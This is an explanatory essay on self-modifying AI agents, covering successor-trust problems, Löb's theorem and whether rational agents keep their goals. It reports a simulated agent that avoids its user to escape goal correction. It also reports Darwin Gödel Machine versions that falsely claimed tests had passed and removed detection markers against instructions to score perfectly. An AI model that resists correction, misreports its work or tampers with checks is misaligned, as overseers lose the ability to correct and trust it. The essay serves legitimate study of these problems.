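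Suppose the chess program is allowed to make a choice whose total value is up to 0.01 less than the best. It considers a successor that would play properly for 60 steps and then type the command. Careless play from then on would lose 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 in value. Discounted over 60 steps, this loss is only 5.5 × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0099. That is within the margin, so the program is allowed to adopt this successor, which would stop playing properly after 60 steps.

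In general, a loss of L that begins *n* steps from now counts for γⁿ × L today. If this may be as large as ε, the loss can be as large as

ε / γⁿ

until it reaches the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). The possible loss therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. Tětek and colleagues also construct a series of successors, each adopting the next, that loses nearly this much, so the formula can't be much improved.

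For the two kinds of mistaken knowledge easiest to compare with this, they prove that the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ) for a wrong utility function and 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) for wrong beliefs. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible losses are as follows.

| Steps since the start | Choices up to 0.01 worse than the best | Utilities wrong by up to 0.01 | Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 |
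|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 44 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 66 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

The errors in the last two columns start out larger because the agent can make them again at every step. With wrong utilities, for example, it may underrate the best action by 0.01 and overrate another by 0.01, and so lose 0.02 a step. But these losses don't grow, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its slightly mistaken standards and so, by Theorem 16, never adopts a successor that does worse by them. The same holds for an agent that discounts too heavily. If an agent has all four imperfections, the losses from each add up, and the part due to poor choices still grows.

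Misjudging a successor can still be harmful. The mistaken beliefs in the table are about how the environment will respond to an action, and in the model, the agent knows what policy each rewrite will give it. If the program adopts a successor because it overlooked a fault in the successor's code, it makes a poor choice, which belongs in the column that grows. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that an agent knows what its rewrites will do, and thought that relaxing this assumption was an important next step.

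Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within the margin in every situation it reaches, so it avoids the growing loss. When it compares its options again at step 60, the loss of 5.5 is no longer remote. The self-modifying program has to stay within the margin only at the start, because a different policy may be making its choices by step 60. This difference is partly a matter of definition. A real program might check each new version of itself as strictly as it checked the first, which would prevent the worst case.

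The growth also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 instead of 0.9, the possible loss takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum. If the program's discounting reflects everything that matters, this is little cause for worry, because the whole loss, discounted to the first step, is worth no more than 0.01. But designers often include a discount factor to make the calculations manageable, and then people who depend on the program at step 60 have good reason to mind that it has stopped playing chess.

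Tětek and colleagues emphasise that these are worst cases. The bound on the growing loss is an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss may be larger after an unlikely observation. Their agents can make any change to themselves at any time, nobody corrects them, and every error stays within a strict limit. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents whose errors vary at random, which might behave quite differently. Designers can use the worst case to check whether a guarantee is possible, and a small margin of error is enough to rule this one out.

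There is little evidence yet about how actual systems behave. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments by Sahoo and colleagues in which measures of whether a system did what people wanted shifted over a short series of updates. What happens over a longer series is, according to the survey, an open question.

### What a realistic agent gives up

A realistic agent keeps its original goal even if its designers specified it incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues concede that the agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct the mistake. The later paper on reward tampering illustrates this with a small simulated world of rocks and diamonds. The designers want an agent to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function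 by standing on certain squares.

A standard learning agent, which resembles the hedonistic chess program, changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the squares that change the function, and gathers rocks. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the function, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended.

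Here the ignorant agent does best, although Theorem 15 had made ignorance look like a defect. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the better choice depends on whether a designer is more worried about accidents to the reward function or about losing the ability to change it. An ignorant agent accepts correction because it doesn't foresee that its later choices will be different. For the same reason, it won't take care to avoid a rewrite that ruins it. (Whether an agent that knowingly let someone change its goal would be irrational is a further question.)

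Realistic agents may also stop learning what their goals should be. If a program starts with a rough utility function and replaces it with better ones as it learns, each replacement changes its goal, so it would do better by its current function if it switched off the learning. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know, such as doing whatever the user intends. Everything the user does is then evidence about that goal. In the world of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. It abandons the rocks because its beliefs have changed, while its goal stays the same.

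The third problem Everitt and colleagues mention is that an agent that always does what looks best may never correct its mistakes about the world. A chess program that wrongly rates an opening as hopeless, for example, will never play it and so never correct the rating. Designers often make a program occasionally try a random move. But the program usually rates a random move below its best one, so a realistic program may remove the instruction to explore and then be stuck with any wrong estimates.

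An agent might also lose its ability to learn without switching anything off. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses work by Wang and colleagues on programs that redesign their own way of learning to improve their performance. The usual guarantees that a program will learn from examples hold only while the range of patterns it can represent is limited. A program that keeps extending this range may become able to fit any corrections it receives without applying them to new cases. A chess program could then accept every correction its designers made and still repeat the mistake in the next game.

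## Programs that must trust their own successors

The realistic chess program keeps its goal because it can predict exactly how each possible successor would play. A program that rewrites itself to become a stronger player can't do this. If it could, it could play its successor's moves itself and would not need the successor. So it has to decide whether to trust the successor's reasoning in general, without being able to predict the moves it will lead to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who makes one of Bratman's partial plans relies on the same kind of trust.

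For a self-improving program, the assumption that plans are reliable has to rest on something other than a forecast of each choice. The strike traveller could rely on such a forecast because, on the night before her trip, she could already make the comparison she would make at breakfast.

### A program that waits for a proof

One possible basis is proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It starts with some ordinary method for doing its task and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and its utility function, which takes the time spent on computing into account. The search routine goes through possible rewrites and possible proofs until it proves a statement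 of the form

u(rewrite now) > u(carry on without this rewrite)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search routine. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. If a rewrite would double the speed of a routine the machine uses constantly, it may be easy to prove that the change would save more time than it takes.

A machine that keeps its current code for now will go on searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrites it would find later. The machine therefore does not accept a small improvement just because it found it first. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for another.

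The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems hasty, since people adopt new software every day because it did well in tests. A more serious problem arises if the successor also acts on proofs. To prove that such a successor will do well, the machine has to assume that what the successor proves is true.

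### Why a program cannot approve its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose program A controls a valve that lets three litres of water into a ten-litre tank. It opens the valve only if it has proved that the tank won't overflow, using a system of axioms and rules called T. Tonight it could switch itself off and leave the valve to B, an exact copy that will read the water level tomorrow. A will do this only if it can prove that B won't cause an overflow.

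A can read B's code, so it can prove that B will open the valve only if T proves that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening it *will* be safe, A also needs the premise that whatever T proves is true. We would accept this premise, since otherwise we would hardly use T. But A can reason only in T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that T cannot prove the premise.

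Let T be any system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

T can therefore prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") only if it can already prove P. For example, it can prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. If it could prove □P → P for *every* statement P, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

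The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic can express facts about what T proves, so one can construct a sentence S equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves S. Then T proves that it proves S, and combining the two gives a proof of P. T can carry out this argument, so it proves □S → □P. Now suppose T also proves □P → P. Then it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. Having proved S, T can prove □S, and P follows.

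Suppose the tank contains nine litres tomorrow. A can prove that opening the valve would be unsafe, because 9 + 3 is more than 10. B would open it only if T also proved that opening it was safe, and then T would be inconsistent. A can't dismiss this possibility as we can, because a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. So A cannot rule out that B, an exact copy of itself, will pour three litres into a nearly full tank.

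The example assumes that B may use proofs of any length. If B considered only proofs of up to a million lines, A could check them all tonight and find out what B would do. But then A would be doing all of B's reasoning in advance and would learn nothing about a successor that can reason further than A can.

A could also adopt the missing premise as a new axiom, giving it a stronger system, T′. It could then trust a successor that used T. But an exact copy of A would now use T′ as well, and T′ can't prove its own soundness any more than T could. A program left running overnight has the same problem, because tomorrow's version of it is also a copy.

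*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating is harder than accepting advice. A has to approve only a single judgement to accept one piece of advice, but it has to approve every judgement B might make before giving B permission to act. The problem extends beyond programs that search for formal proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy depend, become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences like S.

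### Weaker successors and endless delay

One fix is for each program to use a slightly weaker system than the program that built it. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈.

The drawback is that each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even if it is faster. After a hundred rewrites, the program uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that reasons as well as it does. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this until the thousandth rewrite.

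Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless series of agents that avoid the descent. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. But agents that trust their successors too easily can run into the procrastination paradox.

Suppose a program has to press a button on some day, and any day will do. It may leave the button alone today if it can prove that the button will get pressed later. Tomorrow's version will follow the same rule, and the program trusts that version's reasoning, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and does nothing today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and the button never gets pressed.

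This program's goal and its ranking of the options stay the same, unlike those of the retirement saver, who values saving less when the time comes. Its mistake is that every day it draws a false conclusion about what its successors will do. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but may put off a task for ever.

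A deadline would solve the problem. If the button has to be pressed by day 30, the program running that day must press it because it can't leave the job to a later version, and the version on day 29 is right to expect this. A descending series of systems has the same effect, since a program that has reached T₀ can't justify leaving the button to a successor. The series' finite length makes it unattractive but also guarantees that some program presses the button, whereas an endless series has no last program to do it.

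Other repairs restrict the successor or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. B would report its conclusion about the valve, and A would have to accept only that one judgement before opening the valve itself. This might work well for a program that wants an assistant, but A could never hand over its work completely. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction. Any such logic has to block at least one step in the proof of Löb's theorem, for instance the step from proving something to proving that one has proved it. Even if the logic lets A trust B without contradiction, A still needs a reason to do so.

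### Trusting later beliefs

People expect their later judgement to be right more often than their present one because they will have thought for longer, though they seldom prove that it will be correct. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a theory that makes this idea precise. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more.

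The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But this assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, and a bookmaker who is better at arithmetic can always win money from a slower bettor. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement. If the reasoner's probabilities are used as prices for bets, no trader using a feasible method of calculation should be able to win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

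A reasoner that satisfies this requirement comes to trust its later beliefs. If φ is a mathematical statement and p is some probability, then in the long run, and approximately,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 0.5 to a remote digit of π being even, and will have computed much more by next week. Its probability today, conditional on next week's probability being above 0.9, is about 0.9 or more. The reasoner assumes only that next week it will be right about as often as its probabilities imply. Löb's theorem is about proof and doesn't apply to this kind of probabilistic trust.

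However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, and a program may have to choose its successor at the start, when such a reasoner's beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and A needs to know what B will do.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for a comparable result about choices. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. If every earlier stage of an agent trusts the later stages, the agent's properties "tile", meaning that they repeat from one stage to the next.

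Their simplest theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, both policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. But this agent has already decided what to do in every situation, so it never has to trust reasoning it hasn't yet done.

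An agent that decides one choice at a time has to trust its other choices, and sometimes it shouldn't. In one example, someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 dollars on average and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 dollars, so it presses red. If it could rewrite itself to press green on the other occasion, it could press green now and get 10 dollars.

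Demski and colleagues assume that these coordination failures don't occur. They then prove that the agent will not strictly prefer to rewrite itself, even if all it knows about a later choice is which rule will produce it. This is close to what A needs, since the agent trusts a method without knowing its results. But the proof requires the agent to rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also covers only rewrites that change a single choice and can't set off further rewrites.

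Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches and hope to weaken the assumptions with a version of logical induction. One difficulty is that an updateless agent judges policies by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. It is also hard to learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any time most of its consequences are still to come.

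### Testing instead of proving

Programs that rewrite themselves already exist, and they rely on tests to evaluate their changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change will help, even one as simple as giving a coding program a new tool. The tool might help or hinder the program, depending on the task and on how the program's language model was trained.

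Their system starts with one program, which uses a language model and two simple tools to write and edit code. In each round, the system picks a program from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That program reads the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on a set of programming problems. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

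After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems it was given from the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. It had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a language model choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues had the original program make all the changes, instead of its improved descendants, progress soon slowed.

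The system could not change its language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing which program to modify next. Zhang and colleagues also ran everything in isolated environments where a bad version could do little harm. The system therefore needs much less trust in its successors, because it can test a useless one and go back to an earlier program in the archive. At iterations 4 and 56, it built on versions that scored worse than their parents, and this led to better ones later. A can't test B on the real tank in this way, because the first mistake would be an overflow.

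Test scores are also only estimates. If a program solves about half of 60 problems, chance gives its score a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a version that scores slightly better than its parent may be worse. Picking the highest scorer partly rewards luck. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the chosen version solved 38% of the 50 problems used in the search but only 30.7% of the whole set. The original solved 14.2%, so most of the improvement was real. A version developed on SWE-bench also beat the original on Polyglot, solving 28.9%, although it was never tested on those problems during development.

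Good scores on programming problems don't directly show that a program will produce good successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, since modifying oneself is also a programming task. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns et al. (2025) had a program edit itself in a similar way, and its score on a sample of SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive a program's whole line of descent is. This measure is closer to what is needed to judge a successor that will choose its own successors.

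The assumption that good programmers are good at improving themselves looks weaker outside programming, because a program that gets better at writing poems need not get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the program rewrite both the procedure it uses for its task and the procedure it uses to make improvements. The program did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming and better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Among other things, it gave itself a lasting memory and a record of its past performance. An improvement procedure developed on paper review and reward design also helped with grading solutions to mathematics problems. But in the main experiments the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and the results don't show that such improvement can go on indefinitely.

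Tests can also favour a program that has defeated their purpose. The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run none. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and their colleagues had the system try to stop this. A program added special markers to its record whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one, and the program lost points from a maximum score of 2.

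One version scored 1.67 by detecting invented results and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the markers that the check detected, despite instructions not to change them. This kind of cheating happened even though the checking code was hidden from the programs while they modified themselves, and it was more frequent when the code wasn't hidden.

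The cheating version was the better successor according to the score, much as tampering with the chessboard software would count as success for the realistic chess program. Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose axioms defined utility by the same score might have proved that removing the markers was an improvement, and then removed them.

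## Is it irrational to give up a goal?

A program that writes its own successor also has to decide whether to give the successor the same goal. Many writers on AI accept Omohundro's conclusion that a rational agent would usually keep its goals if it could.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that giving up a goal is not instrumentally irrational, because an agent that does so does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She neglected nothing that the goal required on Monday, because nobody had offered her any cake. Declining on Tuesday doesn't frustrate the goal, because she no longer has it. There seems to be no time at which she both has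 the goal and fails to pursue it.

On this argument, instrumental rationality permits agents to abandon their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will. Keeping a goal is still usually useful for achieving it. The permission would nonetheless matter for the thesis of instrumental convergence, that almost any ultimate goal gives an intelligent agent reason to pursue certain means, such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping its goal. Supporters of the thesis want to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. If rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, they can't infer from its rationality alone that the agent will keep it.

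### Rational means and rational ends

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends based on reasons. If a medical student drops out on a whim despite having had excellent reasons to become a doctor, she violates ends-rationality, but she doesn't violate means-rationality merely by ceasing to study anatomy.

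Supporters of the convergence thesis can't easily appeal to ends-rationality. They usually pair the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If there were reasons to prefer some ends to others, a very intelligent agent might discover them and change its goal. So ends-rationality could lead an agent to give up its goal as easily as to keep it.

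Other reasons for keeping a goal are not instrumental either. Gandhi would presumably refuse a pill that made him willing to murder, and we find his refusal sensible partly because he believes murder is wrong. Someone whose life goes better when her values are consistent would harm herself by giving up that consistency. But an agent with no moral beliefs and no welfare would have neither reason, and the convergence thesis is supposed to cover such agents too.

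The argument therefore depends on what means-rationality requires, and so on the narrow-scope and wide-scope readings of the means-end principle.

Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that you must intend M to achieve it, then rationality requires you to intend M.

Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you must intend M to achieve it, you intend M.

Suppose a student intends to pass a test, believes that she must intend to study in order to pass, and doesn't intend to study. On the narrow-scope reading, she has to intend to study. On the wide-scope reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, she can comply by intending to study, giving up the goal of passing, or ceasing to believe that passing requires studying.

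The third way looks like wishful thinking, and the encyclopedia presents this as an objection to the wide-scope reading, which treats all three ways alike. A defender can answer that the means-end principle is not the only principle of rationality. If the student has good evidence that she won't pass without studying, giving up that belief violates a requirement on belief. No similar requirement obviously forbids her to give up the goal of passing.

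The means-end principle does not require Ronya to keep her goal. On the wide-scope reading, she complies with the principle by dropping the goal, and on the narrow-scope reading, the principle stops applying to her once she drops it. But on both readings, an agent violates the principle if she still has a goal and leaves out a means she believes necessary, and the main objection to the timing argument describes such an agent.

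### Marian and the button

In a simplified version of an example from the paper, Marian wants to paint a certain wall blue. The job takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all that day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she has no interest in the wall.

According to the timing argument, someone who has a goal on day 1 and gives it up by day 2 is never instrumentally irrational. She works towards the goal on day 1, and when she stops on day 2 she no longer has it.

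Critics object that she is irrational on day 1, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Keeping her goal is a necessary means to getting the wall painted, but she gives the goal up.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will lack a necessary means later, so Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If she threw away her brushes, she would wake up wanting to finish the wall and be unable to, whereas if she gave up the goal, the half-painted wall would frustrate nothing she wants. Abandoning a goal leads to failure only after the agent has stopped having it, so Marian fails by the standard of the goal she used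 to have, but never by the standard of a goal she has at the time.

The rejoinder is that a person is means-irrational when she doesn't take the means she believes necessary, whether or not she achieves her goal. A traveller whose train breaks down isn't irrational for arriving late, but someone who wants a blue wall and never gets round to buying paint is irrational even if a neighbour happens to paint it for her. Marian fails to take the means she believes necessary on day 1. Her reason for keeping the brushes that day is that the wall won't get painted without them, and she has exactly the same reason to press the button.

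Kolodny and Brunero's version of the means-end principle supports the rejoinder, because on the same evening Marian both has the end and neglects a means she believes necessary to it. Unlike the doctoral student with her final paperwork, she can't trust herself to form the intention later, since she knows she won't want to paint tomorrow unless she does something about it tonight.

So the timing argument seems to fail for Marian. That doesn't show that it fails for Ronya, who drops her goal rather than keeping it and neglecting it. Marian could have met the wide-scope requirement in the same way, by giving up on the wall that evening. A critic might object that Ronya also omits a necessary means, since people don't achieve goals they have dropped. But the same objection would apply to the student who decides that the test isn't worth the studying. If keeping an end always counted as a necessary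 means to it, dropping an end would always be irrational, and there would be no second way to meet the wide-scope requirement.

The critic can answer that the student hasn't changed what she ultimately cares about. She drops the test because she would rather spend the time on something else, and her utility function stays the same. Her case differs from that of an agent that stops valuing something it pursued for its own sake and gains nothing by its present standards. This distinction seems fair, but the means-end principle gives no basis for it, because the principle applies to intentions of every kind.

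A person can simply stop intending something when she reconsiders it, but a program that edits its own utility function has to choose the edit as one action among others, while the old function still guides its choices. This makes the program more like Marian at the button than like Ronya going to bed, so the delay objection is strongest for the agents the convergence thesis is about.

### Two ways to add up the future

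In the expected-utility model, the disagreement becomes one about a subscript. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the utility functions the agent has at those times. At time 1, it could value a course of action in either of two ways:

By its present goal: E[u₁(s₁) + u₁(s₂) + u₁(s₃) + …]

By the goal it will then have: E[u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + u₃(s₃) + …]

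E stands for the expected value. Everitt and colleagues' realistic chess program uses the first formula, and the hedonistic program uses the second. If the agent's goal never changes, the formulas are identical.

Suppose Marian values a finished blue wall at 10 and the nuisance of pressing the button at −1. If she doesn't press it, she will wake up wanting to spend the day reading a novel. She will value that at 12 then, although she doesn't value it at all now.

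| How Marian values the future | Press | Don't press | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her present goal | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Presses |
| By the goal she will then have | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12 | Doesn't press |

The second formula favours whichever goal will be satisfied best, not the loss of a goal as such. If the novel were going to be worth only 6 to her, she would press the button under either formula.

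Several critics have concluded that the timing argument must rely on the second formula, or else on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make ten now in either of two ways, one of which also changes its goal to baking cakes. If it considers only the next step, it is indifferent between them, but if it considers two steps, it keeps its goal because doing so yields twenty paperclips instead of ten.

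But the argument is that giving up a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, not that agents try to give themselves goals that are easy to satisfy. It doesn't depend on the agent being short-sighted. We can express the point by counting failures. Suppose Ronya expects three offers of cake this week.

| How Ronya counts failures | Keep the goal | Drop the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has on Monday | 0 | 3 |
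| By the goal she has when the offer comes | 0 | 0 |

The options tie under the second way of counting, however far ahead she looks. This matches the claim that rationality permits but does not require her to drop the goal. However, the tie depends on counting only failures. If each slice she eats while she has the goal counts as a success worth 1, keeping the goal is worth 3 and dropping it is worth 0.

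On this argument, then, a goal is somewhat like a promise. A person who makes no promises breaks none, and she does no worse *as a keeper of promises* than someone who makes three and keeps them all. That is plausible for promises, which only have to be kept if they are made. It is less plausible for Marian's goal, because she wants the wall to be blue rather than to avoid having an unfulfilled wish about it.

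### Is the first formula part of having a goal?

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, sets out the usual argument that anyone who has a goal must use the first formula. According to the paper, an entity "purely fixated upon maximising this function", and able to foresee that an action will alter the function, will never choose that action. This follows mainly because an agent fixated on one function already scores every future by it. The argument doesn't show that an agent with a goal has to be fixated in this way.

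A better argument starts from the fact that Marian's goal concerns the colour of a wall, not her own state of mind. If she imagines tomorrow with the wall half painted and herself contentedly reading, she is imagining a day on which she doesn't get what she now wants. To rate that day as highly as one on which the wall is blue, she would have to want something different, namely that the wall be blue *if she still cares about it*. Some desires do have this form, like the desire to swim when the moon rises if one still wants to. Someone with only such desires has no reason to preserve them, and the first formula can represent her by giving "no swim, and no wish to swim" the same utility as a swim.

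On this account, choosing between the formulas largely means describing the goal correctly. If an agent has a goal about the world that isn't conditional on the agent continuing to hold it, the first formula is the natural reading, and it gives the agent a reason to keep the goal. But means-rationality doesn't require an agent to have such goals, just as it doesn't require an agent to want blue walls.

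One could go further and argue that an agent with no tendency to protect a goal doesn't really have that goal. An employee who tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but who wouldn't mind losing the wish to finish it, has hardly told the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that instrumental rationality, or some tendency towards it, is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. If that is right, and if the tendency covers necessary means of every kind, then an agent that never bothers to keep its goals doesn't count as pursuing them.

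The suggestion probably can't support such a strong conclusion. A tendency can have exceptions, and people do lose goals they once pursued energetically. Making the definition stricter also creates a problem. If only agents that protect their ends have goals, "rational agents preserve their goals" becomes nearly true by definition, and someone who wants to predict a machine's behaviour must first find out whether it has goals in this stricter sense. A defender of the timing argument can use the broader sense, in which a goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and point out that we know little about how attached an alien mind would be to its ends.

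A more modest case for goal preservation is still possible. Humans seem to care about many things in the way Gandhi cares about not killing, and developers may well build machines that do too, intentionally or not. That would be a good reason to expect such machines to protect their goals. But this is an empirical claim about the agents we are likely to get, so it doesn't cover every intelligent agent, as the convergence thesis was meant to.

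### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Even an agent that uses the first formula will sometimes change its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the convergence thesis, allows several exceptions to goal preservation. If others can read an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting ones that make it a more attractive partner. Others may also reward or punish it for the goals it has. And an agent may have preferences about its own goals, like Pettigrew's Giang, who wants to be a little more frivolous.

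James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström developed the exception about readable goals in a 2020 paper. They argued that an artificial agent whose utility function is at least partly visible might rewrite it to cooperate, bargain, promise, threaten or resist blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy data worth 100 to a program unless it hands over something worth 40. With its present utilities, the program would comply. If it first gives itself a strong enough aversion to giving in to blackmailers, and the blackmailer can see this, he has no reason to make the threat, and the program is 40 better off by its original standards. If he can't see it and makes the threat anyway, the program refuses and may lose the 100.

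Miller and his co-authors suggest that agents in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same utility function, because the same few functions would be best for influencing other agents. An agent's goal might then depend more on which agents it had to deal with than on what it originally wanted.

None of this supports the timing argument. The program that protects itself against blackmail changes its goal because the change serves its present goal, and refusing would be a mistake by that goal's standard. Ronya's case is controversial because she needs no such reason to change her goal.

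The exceptions do show that an agent can't assume that keeping a goal always promotes it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal is. He considers accounts on which an act promotes a goal by making it more probable and accounts based on how well the act fits the goal, and finds that neither kind supports the argument adequately. What counts as promoting a goal becomes an important question when we make claims about all goals at once, but it hardly arises for Marian, since the wall will be blue if, and only if, she presses the button.

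### How often would a random agent keep its desires?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how far such general claims hold. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world might turn out, and supposes that the numbers are random. The number for every outcome has the same average and is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. Knowing the number for one outcome doesn't help predict the others.

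Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change her desires, after which she will certainly choose *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, she never has a reason to change them. Half the time she prefers *a* and is indifferent between the two options, and the other half she prefers *b* and keeps her desires so that she can choose it.

Gallow also lets her care about the change itself, so that "keep and get *a*" and "change and get *a*" may differ in value to her. If she changes, she gets "change and get *a*". If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she values more of "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". She therefore changes only if she values "change and get *a*" more than both of the others. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires with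 probability 2/3. Gallow claims only that the probability is more than a half, because his assumptions allow the values of some outcomes to vary more widely than others.

The bias arises because, if Sia keeps her desires, she will make her later choice using the same desires she now uses to judge it. If keeping her desires left her ten prizes to choose from and changing them still led to a single one, she would keep them with probability 10/11. If each option led to one fixed outcome, with no later choice, the probability would be 1/2. Gallow finds that, for the same reason, Sia favours acts that leave her more choices later, though these need not keep her alive or make her powerful.

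Gallow regards desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means. But his "more likely than not" result applies to decisions like this one, not necessarily to every decision. He didn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face because he knows no natural way to do so, though he thinks the mechanism is general enough to apply to many of them.

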